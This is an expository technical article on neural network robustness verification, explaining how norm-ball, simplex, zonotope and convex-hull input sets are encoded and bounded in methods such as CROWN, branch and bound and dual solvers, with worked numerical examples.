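# How norm-bounded input perturbations are encoded for neural network verification

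## What a verifier proves and where the input set enters

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given set, not only on those tested. The standard case is image classification. A network may label a picture of a seven correctly, yet an attacker can often change the pixels by amounts no viewer would notice and make the network label it "one". Such altered pictures are called adversarial examples. A search that finds none proves little, since it may have missed one. A verifier is a program that constructs a proof covering all permitted alterations at once. The inputs that the proof must cover form the input set, and how this set is encoded affects both the strength of the proof and the time it takes.

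### The problem and the four balls

Let f be a classifier with one output score per class, x₀ an image that it assigns correctly to class y, and X the input set around x₀. The margin against another class j is f_y(x) − f_j(x), the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Robustness means that every such margin stays positive over X, so the verifier has to show, for each j,

min over x in X of f_y(x) − f_j(x) > 0.

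A verifier needs only a lower bound above zero on the difference between the two scores, not the exact minimum. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, compute this difference in an extra final layer, so the network has a single output and the verifier only has to determine its sign. This gives tighter bounds than treating the two scores separately, because their worst cases may lie at different inputs.

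The networks here alternate affine maps with the ReLU function, max(0, z). A neuron's preactivation is the value z = Wx + b that enters its ReLU. If we know which neurons are on and which are off, the whole network is affine and the minimum is easy to find, but N neurons allow up to 2^N on/off patterns, and the general problem is NP-complete. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) noted that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could need several hours for one example on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons.

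The input set is usually a norm ball, which contains all inputs within distance ε of x₀. The common choices are listed below, where δ = x − x₀ is the change and n is the number of pixels.

- **ℓ∞ ball:** max |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Every pixel may change, each by at most ε, as in faint noise over the whole image. The set is a box.
- **ℓ2 ball:** √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε. The limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, which may be spread thinly or gathered in a small patch.
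- **ℓ1 ball:** Σ |δᵢ| ≤ ε. The absolute changes share one budget, and a single pixel may use all of it.
- **ℓ0 ball:** at most t of the δᵢ differ from zero. A few pixels may take any permitted value, as with dead sensor cells or specks of dirt. The ℓ0 count is not a norm, because doubling a change does not double it, and the set is not convex: halfway between two images that each differ from x₀ in one pixel lies an image that differs in two.

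For equal ε, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, so radii in different norms are not directly comparable. For a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues certified average radii of about 1.88 in ℓ1, 0.23 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞.

### The triangle relaxation

Most verifiers avoid the 2^N patterns by replacing each ReLU with something looser and convex. Suppose the preactivation z of a neuron is known to lie between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on and its output h equals z. If u ≤ 0 it is always off and h = 0. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u, called unstable, needs any approximation, and for this case Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gave three linear constraints:

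h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle relaxation replaces a ReLU whose input z ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, by the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is also called the Planet relaxation, after Ehlers's tool. The true ReLU runs along the two lower edges. The upper edge is furthest above it at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l), so halving both l and u halves the maximum error. Ehlers first computed l and u by interval arithmetic, propagating ranges forward one layer at a time, and then tightened them by solving linear programs over the relaxed network.

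The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over the interval [l, u]. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the relaxed problem to optimality for ℓ∞ perturbations. The certified radii were only slightly better than those from a method that needs far less computation, and the smallest attacks they could find were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii. Some of that gap may exist because the attacks missed smaller adversarial perturbations. Still, a better solver for the same triangles evidently does not close it, and the relaxation needs more information than one interval per neuron.

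### Bound propagation on a small network

Linear programs are slow to solve for large networks, and bound propagation is faster. It bounds each activation above and below by a line, then passes these lines backwards through the network until an affine function of the input bounds the output. CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the upper edge of the triangle as the upper line and αz as the lower line, for some slope α between 0 and 1.

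Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden preactivations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, hidden outputs h₁ and h₂, and margin

m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The input set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the given input x₀ = (0, 0), which is a square. The sum h₁ + h₂ is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, so it never exceeds 2 on the square. The true minimum of m is 0.5, so the network is robust.

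1. It bounds the preactivations. Over the square, z₁ and z₂ both range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable.
2. It bounds the activations. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is h ≤ ½z + 1.
3. It goes backwards. Both hidden outputs enter m with a minus sign, so a lower bound on m calls for the upper lines: m ≥ 2.5 − (½z₁ + 1) − (½z₂ + 1) = 0.5 − ½z₁ − ½z₂. Substituting the inputs leaves m ≥ 0.5 − x₁.
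4. It concretizes, that is, it minimises this affine function over the input set. The largest x₁ is 1, so m ≥ −0.5.

The bound is negative, so the result is inconclusive. Plain interval arithmetic gives a looser bound of −1.5 because it allows h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 2 together. The backward pass gives a tighter one because x₂ cancels. In a deeper network, steps 2 and 3 repeat for every layer, and the same procedure computes the preactivation intervals of the later layers by treating each hidden neuron as the output. Computing these intervals takes most of the time. Zhang and colleagues give the time complexity as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons.

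The same network over the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls of radius 1 gives different results.

| Input set | Interval of z₁ and of z₂ | Interval arithmetic | Bound propagation | True minimum of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | [−2, 2] | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 ball | [−1.41, 1.41] | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 ball | [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The true minimum is the same in all three rows because all three balls contain the worst input, (1, 0). Only the proof changes, because it depends on how closely intervals fit the set of pairs (z₁, z₂) that the network can produce. The hidden weights map the ℓ1 ball, a diamond, onto the square [−1, 1]², which two intervals describe exactly. They map the ℓ∞ ball onto a diamond, whose enclosing intervals include corners such as (2, 2) that no input reaches. If instead z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂, bound propagation is exact for the ℓ∞ ball, but for the ℓ1 ball it gives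 an upper bound of 1.5 on h₁ + h₂, although the true maximum is 1.

The slope α has not affected the bounds so far, because no hidden output had a positive weight. It does affect the bound for the margin 2.5 + h₁ − h₂ over the same ℓ∞ ball, which becomes 1.5 + (α − ½)x₁ + (α + ½)x₂. CROWN minimises the area between the two lines by setting α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. Here it sets α = 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5, whereas α = 0 gives 0.5, the true minimum. Any slope in [0, 1] gives a valid bound, so *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to make the bound as high as possible, a method now known as α-CROWN. With fixed preactivation intervals, the best slopes can match the linear program over the triangles. Because α-CROWN can improve the intervals at the same time, it sometimes gives a higher bound than a linear program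 that keeps them fixed.

### Incomplete and complete verifiers

Bound propagation is sound, meaning it never certifies a property that fails. It is incomplete because it may return "unknown" for a property that holds, as it did for the square. A complete verifier gives a definite yes or no for every instance, given enough time. An attack that merely searches for adversarial examples can only disprove properties.

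Branch and bound is the usual way to make an incomplete verifier complete. It splits any problem that the bounds cannot settle into smaller problems and bounds each one. In the example, the verifier can split on the sign of z₁. If z₁ < 0, then h₁ = 0 and the bound becomes 1.5 − ½(x₁ − x₂), which is at least 0.5 on the square, so this branch needs no further splitting. If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = z₁ exactly, but the bound is still −0.5. A second split, on z₂, leaves two cases with no approximation, m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ and m = 2.5 − 2x₁. Both are at least 0.5, so the proof is complete with three branches. Splitting the input set also works, though less neatly here. A cut at x₁ = 0 settles the left half with a bound of 1.17 but raises the bound on the right half only to −0.17, so the right half needs further cuts.

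Sound bounds on every branch do not guarantee completeness. Some combinations of signs match no input, and Xu and colleagues pointed out that a bounding method that ignores the split constraints cannot detect such an empty branch and may never decide it. They solve a linear program in these cases. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead adds the constraints to the backward pass with one adjustable multiplier per split, which avoids the linear program and suits graphics processors.

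In practice, the two kinds of verifier work as stages of one tool. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier built on these methods, first runs an attack, then a single pass of bound propagation, and uses branch and bound only if neither settles the question. Even a complete verifier may return "unknown" if it reaches its time limit. Conversely, the formally incomplete method in *E-Globe* (2026), which bounds the minimum from above and below, settles nearly all instances in the paper's tests.

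### Three places where the input set matters

The input set X enters bound propagation in three places. The first is the interval [l, u] of each preactivation. In the first layer, l and u are the minimum and maximum of an affine function over X; in later layers, they come from a backward pass that ends with the same operation. The second is the pair of linear bounds on each activation, whose slopes and offsets depend on l and u and, in more refined methods, on the joint shape of the preactivations. The third is the final concretization. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write bound propagation as a recursion over layers in which X itself appears only in the base case, the minimum of cᵀx over X. For norm balls, this minimum has a closed form in terms of the dual norm.

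In the table, the whole difference between the three balls comes from the intervals and the activation bounds computed from them. Concretization is the only step that refers to the ball explicitly, but it adds no difference here because the final function has the form constant − x₁, and x₁ has the same maximum on all three balls. A verifier that took its intervals from the enclosing square and then concretized over the ℓ1 ball would still report −0.5. Using an enclosing box can loosen the bounds much more in high dimension. Chiu and colleagues observe that the box around an n-dimensional Euclidean ball reaches √n times as far from the centre, which is 28 times for a digit image of 784 pixels.

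Intervals also don't record which input vector produced each preactivation. The neuron hull is the convex hull of all pairs (input vector, output) of one neuron. In the example, the hulls of the two neurons give h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ on the square, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. This bound is exact and requires no splitting.

### Three ways to describe a set

To use more than intervals, a verifier needs a description of X that it can compute with, such as a list of inequalities. An ℓ∞ ball in n dimensions needs 2n inequalities, an ℓ1 ball needs 2^n if one uses only the original coordinates, and an ℓ2 ball needs a single quadratic one. In control problems, where α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, Li and colleagues place a box around the curved region of interest and prove over the whole box that if x lies in the region, then the property holds.

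A second option is to list the vertices, the corners whose convex hull is the set. The ℓ1 ball has 2n vertices and the ℓ∞ ball has 2^n, the reverse of their inequality counts. For 784 pixels, the ℓ∞ ball can be described with 1,568 inequalities but has 2^784 vertices, too many to store. The ℓ2 ball has no finite list of vertices.

The third is the affine image: the set of points c + Gz obtained as z runs over a simpler base set, such as a unit box, a unit ball or a simplex (the points with non-negative coordinates whose sum is at most 1). An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball is a shifted and scaled copy of its own unit ball, with c = x₀ and G = εI. An ℓ1 ball is also the image of a simplex with 2n coordinates, one for each direction in which a pixel can move. This form suits a neural network because the first layer is itself affine. For x = c + Gz,

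Wx + b = (WG)z + (Wc + b),

so the verifier can absorb G and c into the first layer's weights and bias and treat the base set as the input set. The substitution is exact, and it leaves every later layer unchanged.

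## Bounding an affine function over each kind of input set

Concretization, the final step of a backward pass, computes the minimum or maximum of an affine function aᵀx + b over the input set X. For most input sets in use, a closed-form formula gives the exact value.

### Norm balls and dual norms

Write x = x₀ + δ, where the change δ satisfies ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). Then aᵀx = aᵀx₀ + aᵀδ, and only the last term varies. Hölder's inequality limits it:

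|aᵀδ| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

So aᵀx can't fall below aᵀx₀ − ε‖a‖_q. This value is the true minimum only if some permitted change reaches it. For 1 < p < ∞ the following change does:

δᵢ = −ε sign(aᵢ) (|aᵢ| / ‖a‖_q)^(q−1).

Its ℓp norm is exactly ε, because (q − 1)p = q, and multiplying it by a gives −ε‖a‖_q. Therefore

min aᵀx = aᵀx₀ − ε‖a‖_q and max aᵀx = aᵀx₀ + ε‖a‖_q.

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual norm of ‖·‖_p. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. For the ℓ∞ ball, the deviation from the centre value is ε times the sum of the |aᵢ|, since every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction. For the ℓ1 ball, it is ε times the largest |aᵢ|, since the best attack changes a single pixel by ε.

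Zhang and colleagues state the result for every p ≥ 1. In CROWN, the lower and upper bounds on an output generally have different coefficient vectors, so the dual norm must be computed separately for each. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues note in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) that the argument also works for norms outside the ℓp family. For any norm, the dual norm of a is the largest value of aᵀu over all u of norm at most 1.

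Take a = (3, −1, 2) and radius 1. The three balls give these results:

| Input set | Largest deviation | Change that lowers aᵀx most |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | (−1, 1, −1) |
| ℓ2 ball | √(9 + 1 + 4) = √14 ≈ 3.74 | (−0.80, 0.27, −0.53) |
| ℓ1 ball | 3 | (−1, 0, 0) |

Verifying a linear classifier requires only concretization. If the margin at x₀ is m₀ and its coefficient vector is a, the prediction stays the same over the ball exactly when ε < m₀/‖a‖_q. Verifying a ReLU network requires the earlier steps only because its margin isn't affine.

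### Scaled balls, simplices, zonotopes and products

A scaled ball gives each pixel its own range. It consists of the points x₀ + s ⊙ u with ‖u‖_p ≤ 1, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and s holds the semiaxes. Chiu and colleagues use the formula aᵀx₀ − ‖a ⊙ s‖_q for the minimum of aᵀx over this set, which follows from moving the scaling from the input to the coefficients. With p = ∞, this covers any box. For a box, it is simpler to compute the minimum directly by setting each pixel to its lower limit if aᵢ is positive and its upper limit if aᵢ is negative.

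A simplex has no centre of symmetry, so the minimum and maximum of an affine function over it need separate formulas. An affine function reaches its minimum and maximum over a polytope at vertices, which here are the origin and the unit vectors. At those points aᵀx equals 0, a₁, …, aₙ. The minimum is therefore the smaller of 0 and the smallest coefficient, and the maximum is the larger of 0 and the largest coefficient. For a = (3, −1, 2), the range is [−1, 3]. *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* uses the same n + 1 vertices to describe the neuron hull.

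For a zonotope c + Gz, with z in the box [−1, 1]^k, substitution gives aᵀc + (Gᵀa)ᵀz. This is an affine function over a unit ℓ∞ ball, so its minimum is aᵀc − ‖Gᵀa‖₁. Each column of G, called a generator, contributes the absolute value of its dot product with a to the norm. Suppose a = (3, −1, 2) and the generators are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Their dot products with a are 2 and 1, so the minimum is 3 below aᵀc. The smallest box around this zonotope has half-widths 1, 2 and 1, and the minimum over that box is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 below aᵀc. The box gives a looser bound because it lets the second pixel rise when neither the first nor the third does, which the zonotope rules out.

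X is a product set X₁ × X₂ when it restricts two groups of inputs independently, such as two camera images with a noise limit on each. The minimum of an affine function over X₁ × X₂ is the sum of the minima over X₁ and X₂. The ℓ∞ formula is a special case, since a box is a product of intervals. The sum rule fails when the groups share one limit. In a task from Dvijotham and colleagues, an attacker divides a total radius ε between two images of handwritten digits to make the sum of the predicted digits as wrong as possible. An affine function of both images then deviates by at most ε times the larger of the two dual norms, because the best attack uses the whole radius on one image.

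An affine function is harder to minimize over an intersection X₁ ∩ X₂. The larger of its minima over X₁ and X₂ is a valid lower bound, but the true minimum may be higher, so ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls clipped to the valid pixel range need their own algorithms.

The operation counts below leave out constant factors, and n is the number of inputs.

| Input set | Minimum of aᵀx | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | aᵀx₀ − ε‖a‖₁ | n |
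| ℓ2 ball | aᵀx₀ − ε‖a‖₂ | n |
| ℓ1 ball | aᵀx₀ − ε‖a‖∞ | n |
| Scaled ℓp ball with semiaxes s | aᵀx₀ − ‖a ⊙ s‖_q | n |
| Simplex | smallest of 0, a₁, …, aₙ | n |
| Zonotope with k generators | aᵀc − ‖Gᵀa‖₁ | nk |
| Affine image of a k-dimensional unit ℓp ball | aᵀc − ‖Gᵀa‖_q | nk |
| Product X₁ × X₂ | sum of the two minima | sum of the two costs |

The time needed to compute the bound depends little on the number of vertices. The ℓ∞ ball has exponentially many, but the formula requires only n absolute values and their sum, because each pixel can be set independently. A polytope described only by a list of inequalities usually has no such formula, so the verifier has to solve a linear program.

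Computing these bounds takes little time compared with the rest of bound propagation. If every layer has n neurons, one backward step multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. Concretizing the n resulting functions over a norm ball takes about n² operations, so changing the norm has almost no direct effect on the running time. A zonotope with k generators adds about n²k operations, comparable to one more layer when k is close to n. The verifier can avoid repeating this work by absorbing G into the first layer in advance.

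### The cost of an enclosing box

A verifier that accepts only boxes can still handle an ℓ2 or ℓ1 ball by placing a box of half-width ε around it. The proof remains sound because the box contains every point of the ball. But the deviation grows from ε‖a‖₂ (for ℓ2) or ε‖a‖∞ (for ℓ1) to ε‖a‖₁. For the coefficients (3, −1, 2), it grows by a factor of 1.6 for the ℓ2 ball and 2 for the ℓ1 ball.

Replacing an ℓ2 or ℓ1 ball with a box of the same radius loosens the bound most when all the coefficients have the same magnitude. With 784 coefficients of 1, the maximum deviation at radius ε is 784ε over the box, 28ε over the ℓ2 ball and ε over the ℓ1 ball, so the box loosens the bound by a factor of 28 for ℓ2 and 784 for ℓ1. For n inputs, these factors can reach √n and n. They fall to 1 when only one coefficient is nonzero, so the loss depends on how evenly the coefficients' magnitudes are spread across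 the pixels. For coefficients drawn independently from a normal distribution, the factors are about 22 for ℓ2, which is close to the worst case, and 190 for ℓ1.

The loss directly reduces the radius that a verifier can certify for a linear classifier. Suppose the margin at x₀ is 28 and each of the 784 coefficients is 1 or −1. With the exact formula, the verifier certifies every ℓ2 radius below 1 and every ℓ1 radius below 28. If it replaces the ball with the enclosing box, it certifies only radii below about 0.036 in both norms.

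Replacing an ellipsoid with its bounding box can increase the deviation of an affine function by a factor of √n, however elongated the ellipsoid. This happens for the function with coefficients aᵢ = 1/sᵢ, because every entry of a ⊙ s is 1. Chiu and colleagues calculate that the box reaches ‖s‖₂/‖s‖∞ times as far from the centre as the ellipsoid, a ratio close to 1 if one axis is much longer than all the others combined. But that ratio compares only the farthest points, and a loose bound in a narrow direction can make a proof fail as easily as one in a wide direction.

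### Why dual solvers need cheap linear minimisation

Dual solvers compute bounds differently, but they also minimise affine functions over X. Instead of enforcing the equations that connect the layers, they add each equation's violation to the objective, weighted by a multiplier. Any multiplier values give a valid lower bound, and the solver adjusts them to raise it.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows the mechanism. There m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Add the terms μ₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) and μ₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂) to m. Both are zero for any real input, so they change nothing. Now let z₁ and z₂ vary freely over their intervals, without regard to x. The problem splits into one small minimisation per neuron, of μᵢzᵢ − max(0, zᵢ), and one over the input set:

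min over x in X of −(μ₁ + μ₂)x₁ − (μ₁ − μ₂)x₂.

On the square both intervals are [−2, 2]. With both multipliers at 0, each neuron contributes −2 and the input term vanishes, so the bound is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, the same as from interval arithmetic. With both at ½, each neuron contributes −1 and the input term is the minimum of −x₁, which is −1, so the bound is 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5, the same as from bound propagation. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in general, a backward pass evaluates a dual problem at one particular choice of multipliers and ends with a linear minimisation over the input set.

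In deeper networks the input still appears only in an affine term, whatever the multipliers are. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore require X to be a bounded set over which every linear optimisation problem "can be solved efficiently", but it need not be convex. Their examples include a limit on the number of changed pixels, where the optimum is a sum of the largest contributions, and inputs that mark the edges of a spanning tree in a graph, where a standard spanning-tree algorithm finds the optimum. Such discrete sets cause no difficulty because an affine function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, but for the same reason the dual bound is no tighter for the set than for its hull.

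*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma et al., 2020) states nearly the same condition, that the input domain is convex and linear functions are easy to optimise over it. The method puts the input set and the first affine layer in one subproblem, and gives each later layer, with the activations before it, its own subproblem. Neighbouring subproblems have separate copies of the preactivations they share, and the multipliers penalise differences between the copies. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl et al., 2024) uses a tighter relaxation with exponentially many constraints, but still assumes only that linear functions can be minimised efficiently over X.

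The minimisation has to be fast because it runs at every iteration. A layer of 1,000 neurons needs 2,000 bounds, so 100 iterations per bound would mean 200,000 minimisations over X. With a closed formula, a graphics processor can do these in large batches. Solving a separate linear program for each would remove much of the reason for using a dual solver.

These solvers need the minimising point as well as the minimum. Bunel and colleagues pass that point through the first layer and compare the result with the copy of the preactivations in the next subproblem. The solver uses the difference to update the multipliers. For a box, the minimising point is a corner. For an ℓ2 ball, it lies on the surface, in the direction from the centre opposite to the coefficient vector.

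Anyone implementing the ℓ2 case from the papers should check the formula. The subproblem minimises −ρᵀWx, where ρ holds the multipliers and W the first layer's weights, so the minimiser is x₀ + εWᵀρ/‖Wᵀρ‖₂. The 2020 paper prints √ε for ε and ρ for Wᵀρ. The 2021 version corrects the radius but still has ρ, which in general doesn't have the same number of entries as the input. These are presumably misprints, but they matter for soundness, because if a solver evaluates the input term at a point of X that isn't the minimiser, the value is too high and the result may not be a lower bound.

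### Where exact concretization stops helping

Concretizing over the true ball removes looseness only from the last step. The verifier computes the activation bounds earlier, and if it builds them from intervals, they must hold for every combination of preactivations in the box those intervals define.

Suppose 784 ReLU neurons have preactivations zᵢ = xᵢ and outputs hᵢ, and x lies in the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. The true maximum of Σhᵢ is 28, reached when every xᵢ is 1/28. Each preactivation has the interval [−1, 1], so the upper line is hᵢ ≤ ½xᵢ + ½, and the lines sum to ½Σxᵢ + 392. This sum is at most 784 over the enclosing box and at most 14 + 392 = 406 over the ball. The exact formula for the ball nearly halves the bound, but the result is still more than 14 times the true maximum because the constant 392 doesn't depend on x. For the ℓ1 ball of radius 1, the true maximum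 is 1 and the bound is 392.5.

In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute bound propagation's poor performance against ℓ2 changes to such interval-based activation bounds. They tested a network of about 65,000 neurons on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and measured verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. α-CROWN reached 2.5%, and β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, reached 5.0%. A crude baseline, which multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a Euclidean distance, reached 47.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, since Chiu and colleagues describe the benchmarks on which SDP-CROWN works well as networks regularised to keep these factors small. Even so, the baseline uses no activation bounds, and it verified about nine times as many images as the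 better interval-based method. To do better, a verifier has to derive its activation bounds from the ball as well.

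## Rewriting an input set as the affine image of a simpler one

If the input set X is the affine image of a base set B, a verifier can absorb the map x = c + Gz into the first layer and work with z instead of x. The layer's new weights and bias are

W′ = WG and b′ = Wc + b

If the image of B is exactly X, the margin takes the same values over B as over X, even if several z give the same x, so its minimum is the same. If the image contains X and other points, verification over B is still sound but may fail where verification over X would succeed.

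The substitution by itself leaves the results of bound propagation unchanged. A backward pass that ends with aᵀx + r over X ends with (Gᵀa)ᵀz + aᵀc + r over B after the substitution. Both expressions have the same minimum, so the verifier computes the same intervals, activation bounds and final result. The substitution is still useful because some tools accept only one kind of input set and some theorems hold only for one base set. In particular, the neuron hull has a very short description over a simplex.

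### The ℓ1 ball as the image of a simplex

In *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*, Singh and colleagues write the ℓ1 ball in m dimensions as

x = x₀ + εMz, with z in the simplex of dimension 2m.

The matrix M has two columns for each pixel i, the unit vectors eᵢ and −eᵢ. The coordinate of z that multiplies eᵢ is the share of the budget ε used to raise pixel i, and the coordinate that multiplies −eᵢ is the share used to lower it. The shares sum to at most 1 because ε limits the total change across all pixels.

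The encoding produces exactly the changes δ with Σ|δᵢ| ≤ ε. For any such δ, the share |δᵢ|/ε goes to raising or lowering pixel i, according to the sign of δᵢ, and the opposite direction gets 0. These shares are non-negative, sum to at most 1 and reproduce δ. Conversely, if z has shares pᵢ for raising pixel i and qᵢ for lowering it, then |δᵢ| = ε|pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ ε(pᵢ + qᵢ). Since the shares sum to at most 1, summing over the pixels gives Σ|δᵢ| ≤ ε.

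For m = 2, the rows of M are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). If the rows of W are (w₁₁, w₁₂) and (w₂₁, w₂₂), the new first layer has

W′ = εWM with rows ε(w₁₁, −w₁₁, w₁₂, −w₁₂) and ε(w₂₁, −w₂₁, w₂₂, −w₂₂), and b′ = Wx₀ + b.

The hidden weights in the earlier example have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with no bias. For x₀ = (0.6, 0.2) and ε = 0.5, W′ has rows (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), and b′ = (0.8, 0.4). Over the simplex, each preactivation ranges from its constant plus its smallest coefficient to its constant plus its largest. This gives the intervals [0.3, 1.3] and [−0.1, 0.9], so the first neuron is always on and only the second is unstable. The dual-norm formula gives the same intervals because the coefficients come in pairs ±εaᵢ, so the smallest is −ε max|aᵢ| and the largest is ε max|aᵢ|.

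### Boxes, ellipsoids and convex hulls

A box with limits lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ is the image of [−1, 1]ⁿ under the map z ↦ c + Gz, where c is the midpoint (l + u)/2 and G is the diagonal matrix of half-widths (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2. If [0, 1]ⁿ is used instead, c is l and G has the full widths uᵢ − lᵢ on its diagonal.

G can have fewer columns than the image has pixels. A brightness change that adds the same amount, between −ε and ε, to all 784 pixels of a digit image needs only one column, with every entry equal to ε, so z is a single number. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) gives another example where z is a single number, a 4 × 4 grey image in which only one pixel may change, by up to 2 in either direction.

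An ellipsoid with center c is the set of points x satisfying (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1, where P is a symmetric positive definite matrix. For any square matrix G with GGᵀ = P, the ellipsoid is the image of the unit Euclidean ball under the map z ↦ c + Gz, because z = G⁻¹(x − c) has squared length (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c). For example, if P has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2), then G can have rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying G on the right by a rotation gives another factor of P and the same ellipsoid.

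The convex hull of points p₀, …, p_k consists of their weighted averages. The weight of p₀ is 1 minus the other weights, so

x = p₀ + z₁(p₁ − p₀) + … + z_k(p_k − p₀),

where z can be any point of the simplex of dimension k. Here c = p₀, and the columns of G are the differences pᵢ − p₀. For the ℓ1 ball, which has 2m vertices, this recipe needs only 2m − 1 coordinates. The map with M uses one more because it sends the origin of the simplex to x₀, which is not a vertex of the ball. In return, each column has a single nonzero entry.

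Convex hulls also arise when an attacker may replace a word with one of several synonyms. The word's embedding, the vector that represents it in the network, is then one of finitely many points, and the verifier uses their convex hull as the input set. Singh and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues had already modelled such replacements with a simplex in 2019, though Huang's group bounded the network with interval arithmetic. The hull also contains mixtures of synonyms that correspond to no word. A nonlinear network can have a lower margin at a mixture than at any of the words, so the verifier may fail to prove robustness to the synonyms even if its bounds over the hull are exact.

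### Bag-of-words text

A bag-of-words model averages the embeddings of all words in a text, ignoring their order, and passes the average to the classifier. Let the columns of E be the embeddings of the words in the vocabulary, and let z hold the word counts divided by the length of the text. The average is Ez, so c = 0 and G = E. Singh and colleagues let z range over the whole simplex to cover texts of any length with any repeated words.

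After this division, the counts of a text sum to exactly 1, though the simplex also allows smaller sums. Suppose the vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "film", with embeddings (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 3). The average embedding of "good film" is (1, 2), and the second entry of the average is at least 1 for every text. But z = 0 lies in the simplex and gives (0, 0), which no text with these words can produce. Proofs over the simplex are still sound, but they cover more inputs than necessary. We can remove the extra inputs and save a coordinate by using one word's embedding as c and the differences between the other embeddings and c as the columns of G.

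With this correction, the encoding is exact when texts can be any length. The averages of such texts come arbitrarily close to every point of the hull and the network is continuous, so the minimum margin over the hull equals the greatest lower bound on the margin over all texts. For texts of exactly ten words, the hull is too large because every entry of z must be a multiple of 0.1.

In the main text experiment by Singh and colleagues, a classifier identifies one of ten dishes from a photograph and its recipe. The attacker cannot change the photograph but may replace the recipe with any text made from the 1,000 most frequent words in the training data. Robustness over this very large input set means that no such text can change the answer. The two networks that withstood most attacks got no visible benefit from having text. Their accuracies on unaltered data were 86.3% and 87.3%, slightly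 below the 87.8% of a network trained on photographs alone. A third network reached 92.3% on unaltered data, but its accuracy fell to 19.2% under attack.

### Which encodings can be exact

An affine map turns a polytope into a polytope, and every vertex of the image comes from at least one vertex of the base polytope. This is because the points that map to a given vertex of the image form a face of the base polytope, and every face contains a vertex. The image therefore can't have more vertices than the base polytope.

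Every polytope is the affine image of a simplex, because it is the convex hull of its vertices. A simplex of dimension k has k + 1 vertices and a box of dimension n has 2ⁿ, so encoding the box this way takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 coordinates, or 1,023 for ten pixels.

The affine images of boxes are called zonotopes. A zonotope is also a sum of line segments: its points are all the sums of one point from each segment (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021, *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*). It is therefore symmetric about its centre. Each face is also symmetric about its own centre, because it is itself a smaller zonotope. On the face where aᵀx is largest, every generator g with aᵀg ≠ 0 is fixed at one of its two ends, while the others can vary freely.

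In two dimensions, the ℓ1 ball of radius ε is a diamond, the image of [−1, 1]² under the generators ε(½, ½) and ε(½, −½). In three or more dimensions, the ball has triangular faces. Every face of a zonotope has a centre of symmetry, and a triangle has none, so the ball is not the image of a box of any dimension. A verifier restricted to zonotopes has to enclose it in something larger. In three dimensions, the ball is an octahedron, and the cube of the same radius has six times its volume. Combining a diamond in the first two pixels with an interval for the third gives a zonotope with three times the octahedron's volume.

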